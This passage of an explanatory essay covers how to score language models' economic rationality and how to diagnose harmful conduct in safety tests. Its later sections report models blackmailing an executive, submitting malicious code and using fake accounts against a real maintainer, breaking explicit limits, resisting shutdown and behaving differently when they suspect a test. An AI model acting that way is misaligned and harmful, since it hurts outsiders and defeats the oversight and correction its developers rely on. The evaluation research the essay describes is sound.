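A single misreading may also lower all three marks. Suppose the patient files record a test result as 0 or 1, and a model takes 1 to mean healthy when it means ill. Its probabilities of illness will be too low for ill patients and too high for healthy ones, it will refer the wrong people, and it will fail questions about what the codes mean. One extra sentence in the prompt could correct the misreading. Errors can also cancel each other out and keep a mark high.

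### Benchmarks that average many tests

*STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) lists 64 elements of economic rationality, from addition to auction design, and includes multiple-choice questions for 49 of them. Users choose which elements to include in a "report card". GPT-4 Turbo did best of the models tested, answering 63.6% of all the questions correctly. It closed about three-quarters of the gap between guessing and a perfect score on the easiest questions, but did no better than guessing on the hardest. The models are long out of date, but later benchmarks have the same scoring problem.

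STEER marks answers to questions about gambles as right or wrong, generally by comparing them with the choice a risk-neutral person would make. This is fair when the question states that the goal is to maximize expected value. In one question, the model must pick the job with the higher expected salary. The first job pays $82,500, and the second pays $75,000 with a 50% chance of a $20,000 bonus. The second has the higher expected salary, at $85,000, so a model that picks the first has misread the question or miscalculated.

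Another question doesn't state a goal. Drug X has a 35% chance of saving 1,500 patients and a 65% chance of making 500 worse. Drug Y has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 and a 50% chance of making 1,000 worse. On average, X saves more people and harms fewer, so a risk-neutral chooser picks X. A model whose main preference is to avoid harming anyone could pick Y, because Y is less likely to do harm. Marking that choice as an error would treat an unusual preference as a failure of reasoning. Raman and colleagues say they chose risk neutrality as a simple reference point, not because it is right in every circumstance.

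Raman and colleagues also examined one low score closely enough to rule out a preference as the cause. GPT-4 Turbo was worst at maximizing expected utility when the options were medical treatments. Its answers there were noisier but leaned neither towards risk nor away from it, so the low score did not come from caution about patients. The score alone would not have shown this. The benchmark also maps which elements of rationality depend on simpler ones, so an evaluator can trace a failure in a complicated game back to, say, misreading the table of payoffs. Raman and colleagues warn that scores from very different tasks are hard to combine and that their report cards give no overall ranking of models.

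In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models from 2022 to 2024 in six areas, including psychology, economics and game theory. They converted most results to a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the scores reward particular preferences. In economics, a model is rated more rational if it describes itself as less willing to take risks, but also if it is less loss-averse. One question offers a 50% chance of winning $80 and a 50% chance of losing $50. Taking the bet counts as less loss-averse and so raises the model's score, while a general readiness to take risks lowers other scores in the same area. The psychology section also gives credit for agreeing with statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings".

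Cooperation can also either raise or lower a model's score, depending on the section. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The game theory section rewards betrayal when the game lasts for one round or a fixed number of rounds, while the section on collective rationality rewards cooperation when the game has no fixed end. Both standards have a basis in theory, because the prospect of future rounds can make cooperation worthwhile. But a model that always cooperates will lose marks in one section and gain them in the other, so its average score won't show that it always cooperates.

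Most of the models, including GPT-4, scored below people in the game theory section, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the games are too complex for the models. But a model that understood the prisoner's dilemma and cared about the other player would also score badly. To tell whether a low score comes from misunderstanding the game or from caring about the other player, the evaluator could ask the model which action earns it the most, then check whether the model takes that action.

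Scores in most of the areas were correlated, which is an argument for averaging them. If one general ability underlies all the scores, the average measures it better than any single score. However, that ability may just be understanding long questions, and the exceptions matter for a diagnosis. GPT-3.5, for example, scored well on reasoning and belief but poorly on action.

### A perfect score with the wrong probabilities

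Another kind of index checks only whether choices are consistent with one another, so it doesn't need right answers. Economists give someone a series of budgets at different prices. If the person buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, economists infer that the person likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle was cheaper, they infer that the person strictly prefers the first. Choices are inconsistent when these inferences form a cycle that includes at least one strict preference. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that when there is no such cycle, some utility function fits every choice.

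Afriat proposed the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) in 1973 to measure how far choices depart from this standard. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example with two purchases. The table uses tea and coffee as the goods and a budget of $100 for each purchase.

| Purchase | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Bundle bought | Cost of the other bundle at these prices |
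|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.50 | $1.00 | 40 tea, 80 coffee | $50 |
| Second | $1.00 | $0.50 | 100 tea | $80 |

Both times, the buyer passed up the other bundle although it was cheaper, so the inferences form a circle. To calculate the index, we count a bundle as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction *e* of the budget. We then lower *e* from 1 until the circle breaks. Once *e* drops below 0.8, the $80 bundle no longer counts as affordable, so the index is 0.8. Someone whose choices contain no circle scores 1.

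A model can score 1 with badly wrong beliefs. Suppose it can buy tickets that pay $1 if a fair coin lands heads and others that pay $1 if it lands tails, but it thinks heads has a 90% chance. If its utility is the logarithm of money, it will spend 90% of its budget on heads at any prices, which is perfectly consistent. With a budget of $100 and both tickets at 50 cents, it ends up with $180 after heads or $20 after tails. At the true odds, this gamble is worth $60 to the model (the square root of 180 × 20), but it could have had $100 for certain by splitting the money evenly.

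A model that knew the coin was fair but valued money nine times as much after heads would buy the same tickets and also score 1. A model with no single belief could do the same. Dembo and colleagues point out that some utility function may still fit the kind of choices Ellsberg described, even though no single set of probabilities can explain them.

People's choices can be highly consistent without fitting a single belief and utility function. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, asked 501 American adults to divide tokens between events in a simulated stock market without telling them the probabilities. The average CCEI, a consistency score with a maximum of 1, was 0.97, and 44% of participants made perfectly consistent choices. But only 1.8% made choices that fit a single belief combined with a single utility function that was neutral or averse to risk.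 Allowing for a standard form of ambiguity aversion added one person. The belief-and-utility test required an exact fit, so a small mistake could make someone fail it, but a separate measure of how far choices were from fitting also suggested that small mistakes weren't the whole explanation.

### Why 0.8 doesn't mean 20% waste

Many studies treat an index of 0.8 as evidence that someone wasted 20% of their income. Echenique objects that waste implies a cheaper way to reach the same goal, and no fixed goal fits these choices. Even if waste only means paying more than necessary for the same goods, the figure is different. In the example, buying each bundle at the other bundle's prices would have cost $130 in total instead of $200, a saving of 35%.

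*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) defends the index with a more careful reading. An index of 0.8 means that, for at least one utility function, the buyer could not have saved more than about 20% on any purchase and been equally satisfied. For every other ordinary utility function, the buyer could have saved about 20% or more on at least one purchase. The index therefore reflects the largest possible saving on a single purchase, not the average saving across purchases.

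For this reason, the index can't measure how often someone is inconsistent. Echenique describes two shoppers who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period, yet both score 0.8. In another example, the shopper with the more stable tastes scores lower.

A high score may also mean only that the test was easy. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in an earlier study of four kinds of spending decision, but that the study used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. With few budgets, choices have few chances to form a circle. An evaluator can check for this by calculating the index for a program that chooses at random from the same budgets. If the program also scores close to 1, the model's high score is weak evidence that its choices are consistent.

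### Three penalties in place of one

Andrews proposes three separate penalties, all of which an evaluator can calculate from a model's answers without knowing what actually happened.

| Penalty | What raises it | What a penalty of zero still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the best Dutch book | Probabilities that don't fit together | Probabilities that fit together but are wrong |
| 1 − CCEI | Choices that form a circle | Consistent pursuit of a harmful goal |
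| 1 − *E* | Choices that don't fit one belief and one utility function | A wrong belief, a harmful goal or both |

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of being ill and an 80% chance of being healthy. Someone could sell the model two tickets, one for 30 cents that pays $1 if the patient is ill and one for 80 cents that pays $1 if the patient is healthy. The seller collects $1.10 and pays out $1, for a sure profit of 10 cents. The penalty is that profit divided by the $2 at stake, or 0.05. A model that gives 40% and 60% has a penalty of zero, even if the right figures are 8% and 92%.

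The third penalty is for models whose probabilities fit together and whose preferences are consistent, but that fail to combine the two. A model might buy tickets on the same patient twice, with no new evidence in between.

| Purchase | Price of an "ill" ticket | Price of a "healthy" ticket | Budget | "Ill" tickets bought | "Healthy" tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 cents | 40 cents | $52 | 60 | 40 |
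| Second | 40 cents | 60 cents | $104 | 80 | 120 |

The second bundle would have cost $96 at the first prices, above the $52 budget, so the two choices don't form a circle and the CCEI is 1. But in the first choice, the model buys more of the "ill" tickets even though they are more expensive. Unless it likes risk, this makes sense only if it believes the chance of illness is at least 60%. By the same reasoning, the second purchase makes sense only if it believes the chance is at most 40%.

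Andrews measures the conflict by ignoring differences between holdings unless the smaller is less than a fraction *e* of the larger. *E* is the highest value of *e* at which the conflict disappears. In both purchases the smaller holding is two-thirds of the larger, so *E* is 2/3 and the penalty is 1/3.

Preferences can still raise this penalty as if they were faults. Ambiguity aversion raises it, and so does a taste for risk that depends on whether the patient is ill. Andrews acknowledges this and suggests weaker tests that allow for such preferences. The penalty also doesn't detect when a chooser always values money more in one state, because the resulting choices look the same as those produced by a different belief.

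None of the three penalties measures accuracy or comprehension, so a model that swapped "ill" and "healthy" in every question could score zero on all of them. Random answers and sensitivity to wording can raise all three. Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model has some belief and some utility function, but that "both could be terrible". A triage model with a preference for missing ill patients would pass if its decisions consistently served that preference. Using the penalties in training could therefore make a model more consistent without improving its goals. Andrews also found no earlier study that had applied the third test to language models.

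### When beliefs and preferences move in opposite directions

An average can also hide changes between versions of a model. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave classic psychology questions to four families of models, comparing an older version of each with larger and smaller versions of a newer one. Six questions were about preferences and ten about beliefs. The table shows the results they highlight for two families.

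| Models, from older to newer and larger | What the figures count | Older | Newer, smaller | Newer, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus | Preference answers like most people's, out of 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Correct belief answers, out of 10 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Across the model families, larger and newer models answered belief questions more rationally, but their answers to preference questions became more human-like and less rational by the standard of expected utility. Suppose a new version of a model improves from 2 to 6 rational answers on the belief questions and falls from 5 to 1 on the preference questions. It scores 7 out of 16 both times, and a developer who tracks only the total will think nothing has changed.

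One preference question illustrates what "human-like" means. When people have just received $1,000 and must choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more, most take the sure $500. When people have received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, most gamble. The possible final sums are the same in both cases, so someone who cares only about those sums should make the same choice each time.

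Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback made the larger models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improved their beliefs. Telling a model to act as a rational investor made its answers only modestly more rational. The study has six preference questions, so one answer moves the score by 17 percentage points, and all the models it tested are now old.

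Later tests suggest that the pattern for preferences doesn't extend to models that reason before they answer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) scored models on how often their decisions obeyed four basic axioms of expected utility, and found that switching on reasoning raised the score. They then examined Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, in more detail and found that it took stated probabilities almost at face value, showed little loss aversion and usually picked the option with the higher average payoff. This agrees with Mikaelson and colleagues' finding that many newer models are nearly risk-neutral about small gambles.

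But the reasoning models also showed almost complete ambiguity aversion, nearly always choosing a known 50% chance over unknown odds. The four axioms concern gambles with known probabilities, so scores on them don't measure this aversion. It is also unclear whether the choice reflects a preference, since a pessimistic belief about the unknown odds would lead to the same choice. The matched bets described earlier would help to separate the two.

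### Reporting tendency, reliability and competence separately

An alternative is to stop treating preferences as right or wrong. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard et al., 2025) puts models in situations where two reasonable goals conflict, and reports three scores. The *litmus score* describes how the model trades one goal off against the other. The *reliability score* measures how consistent its choices are. The *competency score* measures how well it does on the same or a very similar task with one clearly stated goal.

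In one test, the model repeatedly assigns tasks to workers and has to balance efficiency against equal treatment. If its litmus score is halfway between the two, the model may be deliberately balancing them. It may also be switching between them at random, which would lower its reliability score, or aiming for the most efficient assignment and failing to find it, which would lower its competency score. Fish and colleagues therefore argue that a tendency is meaningful only if the reliability and competency scores are both high.

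The tested models were released between May 2024 and November 2025. Newer models generally had higher reliability and competency, and most of the recent ones scored well on both. The results of a test of patience hardly changed across 36 versions of the prompt, which is good evidence that wording alone does not explain them. Models that favoured equality between workers also tended to lean more towards the US Democratic Party in two separate evaluations of political bias, so the equality score may reflect something broader than one task.

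Litmus scores also avoid a conflict between standards. Fish and colleagues note that some earlier studies rate a model as good if it plays to win and others if it cooperates, which are opposite goals in the prisoner's dilemma. A litmus score can measure how much a model cooperates, and users can decide whether that is good.

The litmus score can still mix preferences with beliefs. A model that prefers $100 today to $120 next year may be impatient, or it may doubt that the later payment will arrive. A model with that doubt could still score well on reliability and competency if it held the doubt in every version of the prompt and did the arithmetic correctly. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator would have to ask how likely the model thinks each payment is, or state in the prompt that both are certain.

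### When one number is useful

Composite scores have practical advantages. An evaluator with 50 candidate models can use one to discard the weakest before starting a full diagnosis. A developer can apply the same formula to every new version and look into any sudden change. One number is also easier to explain to a hospital board than 20. Some scores are easy to calculate, which is the main reason the CCEI is popular with economists.

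How much an average reveals about individual marks depends on how high it is and how many marks it combines. With three equally weighted marks between 0 and 1, the lowest possible mark is three times the average minus 2. An average of 0.95 therefore guarantees that no mark is below 0.85, while an average of 0.7 guarantees only that none is below 0.1. With ten marks, even an average of 0.95 allows one of them to be 0.5. A composite is therefore more useful for confirming that a model is good at everything than for describing a middling model.

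A score becomes less informative when developers use it as a target. A developer could raise Model A from 0.7 to 0.8 by perfecting its comprehension and its use of the payoffs. Its belief accuracy would still be 0.4, and it would keep sending the wrong patients home. Requiring a minimum score on each part prevents this.

Anyone who publishes a composite should at least publish these details beside it:

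- the mark for each part, with its margin of error
- the weights, and whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking
- which preferences count as correct, especially attitudes to risk and cooperation
- the results of the comprehension checks, including how the other marks change when the prompt is clearer
- how much the marks vary when the evaluator repeats or rewords the questions

The fourth item is the most useful for Model C. If rewriting the prompt raises the model's comprehension mark from 0.4 to 0.9 and leaves its other marks unchanged, its average rises from 0.7 to about 0.87 without any training.

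## Safety tests: misconduct, mistaken beliefs and unclear instructions

When a model does something harmful in a safety test, an evaluator also has to work out why. The model may think the people around it are simulated, so nobody gets hurt. It may know they are real but care too little about them. Or it may think its instructions permit the act.

As with referrals, we can't tell from one choice whether a model has a mistaken belief or cares too little about harm. Suppose a model values finishing a task at 1 and harming a real person at −H. If it thinks the person is real with probability *p*, its expected loss from the harm is *p* × H, and it goes ahead when that is below 1. A mistaken model with a *p* of 5% and an H of 10 has an expected loss of 0.5, as does an uncaring model with a *p* of 100% and an H of 0.5, so both do the harm. In a real job where both are 95% sure that the people are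 real, the mistaken model holds back because its expected loss is 9.5, while the uncaring model goes ahead because its expected loss is only 0.475.

| Explanation for the harm | Forecast for real use | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the target was simulated | Harm where the model makes the same mistake | Better evidence about its surroundings |
| Cared too little | Harm wherever it helps with the task | Training that changes its priorities |
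| Thought the instructions allowed it | Harm wherever instructions leave the same gap | Clear limits on what the task covers |

### Two beliefs about being tested

A model that writes "this is a test" may mean that nothing it does has real consequences. It then has less reason to hold back, so the test overstates its rate of misbehavior in real use. But it may also mean that someone is judging its conduct, which gives it more reason to behave and leads the test to understate that rate.

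Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) found that a model's misconduct varied with whether it said its situation was real. Claude Opus 4, now an old model, handled email for a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. In many runs it threatened to reveal the affair. When the prompt asked the model to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test.

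The 55.1% figure isn't a reliable forecast for real use, because the researchers didn't assign the beliefs. The model formed its own belief in each run, and careful reasoning might lead it both to notice that the story is contrived and to reject blackmail. The gap would then appear even if the belief had no effect on the choice. To find out whether the belief affects the choice, an evaluator has to change the belief.

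### Replaying a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried this after an incident in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) recounts that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute couldn't say at first how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

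In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from the point just before it submitted the code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary, then let the model continue with simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed. They first removed wording that described real people as "personas", then added clarifications at nine levels, from none to 16, with 25 replays at each level.

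Mythos 5 kept attacking at the same rate regardless of how many clarifications the summary contained. With all 16, it continued in all 25 replays, which would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 89%. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing. When they told the model in an added section that the targets were real outsiders and not to attack them, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

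The clarifications addressed several possible explanations at once. Some stated that the maintainer was real or that the internet was live, and others that real people would suffer, that the targets were outside the authorised scope, or that the attack wouldn't help to find the hidden data. The attack rate didn't fall, which counts against all the simple explanations in which one missing fact caused the attack. If it had fallen, it would have been impossible to tell which kind of information was responsible.

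Unclear instructions remain a partial explanation, because the edited summary still listed steps for continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that limits on a task would usually come from the developer's or user's prompt. The explicit ban worked in 22 of 25 replays, but it restated the facts as well as giving an order, so the result doesn't show whether the model came to care about the maintainer or just obeyed.

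### Whether the model believed the edits

If telling a model that its target is real stops the attack, its belief about the target probably affected its decision. If the attack continues, the model may believe the statement and not care, it may not believe the statement, or its belief may have changed too little to alter the decision. For example, with an H of 10, a model that raises *p* from 2% to 8% still goes ahead, because 10 × 0.08 = 0.8, which is below 1.

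The researchers checked by asking the model separately about its situation. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said this. But a reported belief may differ from the one behind the action, and the answers depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did, while Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed little or none.

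Mythos 5's answers also changed during the attack. The researchers questioned it after every turn in the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it said the maintainer was simulated. So the clarifications may have changed its belief at the start, but the change may not have lasted until the harmful step.

New evidence doesn't seem to explain the drift. Another model, Opus 5, assessed what Mythos 5 had seen in each replay. It found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 cases, no net evidence in 6 and evidence for a link in 1. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion lets it continue the task.

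The usual division between beliefs and preferences is less useful when a model's false belief results from its goal of finishing a task. An evaluator can normally correct a false belief with better evidence, but in this case the model may dismiss that evidence. The fault is then in how the model's goals influence its reasoning.

Two other findings support the same conclusion, but less strongly than they appear to. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, such as inferring from signs of an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was not human. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. But the maintainer was real, and bad arguments for that conclusion would be easier to overlook because it was true. In a September 2026 assessment of other incidents, Anthropic found that fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to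 recognise signs of the real internet when they saw each piece of evidence in isolation. Those copies had no task to finish, but they also hadn't seen the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation.

An evaluator could distinguish motivated reasoning from a general tendency to suspect simulations by testing a model where concluding that the system is real would help it reach its goal. For example, the rules might allow an action only on live systems, and the model might need that action to finish its task. A model that generally suspects simulations should still say the system is simulated, while one engaged in motivated reasoning should argue that the system is real.

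### Similar incidents with different causes

Anthropic's assessment covers incidents in which models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. In July, the company said the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation, which made the incidents look more like operational failures. By September, it regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. It had also replayed three of the incidents with edited evidence.

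| Model | What it said about the target | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Clearer signs of reality had little effect on its actions; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Simulated, then real | It had stopped in the incident on realising its mistake, but most replays continued the attack |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often after clues that it lacked authorisation |

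Opus 4.7 is the model that most plausibly misread its task. It knew that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Clearer limits would probably have prevented many of these attacks, though Anthropic still calls the model reckless for not checking. Such limits would help less with Mythos 5, which kept attacking even as it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

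Mythos 5's statements about simulation are also hard to take at face value. It was more willing to admit possible harm when told that outside observers wouldn't see its answers. Its internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from what it represented internally or overstated its confidence.

### Lower attack rates in newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

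| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

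GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but if the stated reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack when the obstacles are smaller, while Opus 5.5 should still refuse.

Opus 5.5 may also have refused because it suspected a test. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested than Mythos 5, which mentioned this in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised an evaluation. Both could have contributed, and the attack rates alone can't show how much each did.

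GPT-6 Astra's figure of 32% may instead overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of runs it stated, correctly, that its tools were returning made-up results. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise treating such misconduct as important evidence, because models also mistake real situations for simulations. They cite an OpenAI figure that models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. At that rate, a model that did harm half the time when it suspected a simulation, and never otherwise, would do harm in about 4 of every 1,000 real tasks that gave it the opportunity. The share could be far higher in security work, where real systems look like exercises.

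### Conflicting orders and shutdown

Some of the institute's exercises contained a contradiction. XenoSpectrum reports that the instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, and that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against manipulating people. A model that breaks an explicit limit because it can't finish the task otherwise has wrongly ranked the task above the limit, which is different from not realising there was a limit.

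Researchers had a similar dispute in 2025 over models that resisted being shut down. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models, notably OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown and kept working, in some runs even after being told to allow it. Many readers took this as a sign that the models wanted to keep running.

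Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), pointed out that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which came first. When they stated that the shutdown took priority even if problems remained, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade's researchers replied in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) with tests of more models and wordings. Clearer instructions often reduced resistance, but some models still interfered when explicitly told not to. Resistance also depended on whether the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

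The clearer wording shows that uncertainty about priorities caused much of o3's original behaviour. o3 may still have had a preference for continuing, since a model with a mild preference might obey a clear order. The remaining resistance in other models doesn't prove a wish to survive, because it could also come from a strong habit of finishing tasks, or from talk of survival prompting a model to play a familiar character. Whichever explanation is right, the original result is a useful warning for developers whose instructions are often ambiguous.

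### Changing one thing at a time

A better test starts from one scenario, changes one element in each version, and separately checks whether the model registered the change.

| Element | Example of the change | Question for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The target is a real outsider, or part of the exercise | Who would this action affect? |
| Stakes | The damage is trivial, or serious | How bad would the result be? |
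| Instructions | The rules forbid the action, permit it, or don't mention it | What do the rules allow? |

The evaluator should ask these questions in a copy of the conversation, once at the start and again just before the harmful step, because the model's beliefs can change in between. If the model's answers consistently describe the target as real and it attacks as often as before, a lack of care becomes a more likely explanation. If its answers keep describing the target as simulated, the test hasn't measured how much it cares about real people.

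The model may also never have considered who would be affected. In the replays of the institute's incident, models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. To test whether inattention is the cause, the evaluator can ask the model, during the task itself, who would be affected. If the attacks then stop, the model could recognise the harm but wasn't checking for it, although the question may also have hinted at the right answer.

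With only 25 runs per version, the difference between two attack rates near 50% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 40% takes nearly 100 runs per version. The evaluator should also ask the model in every version what it thinks the exercise is for, because overemphasizing that everything is real may make it suspect a test.
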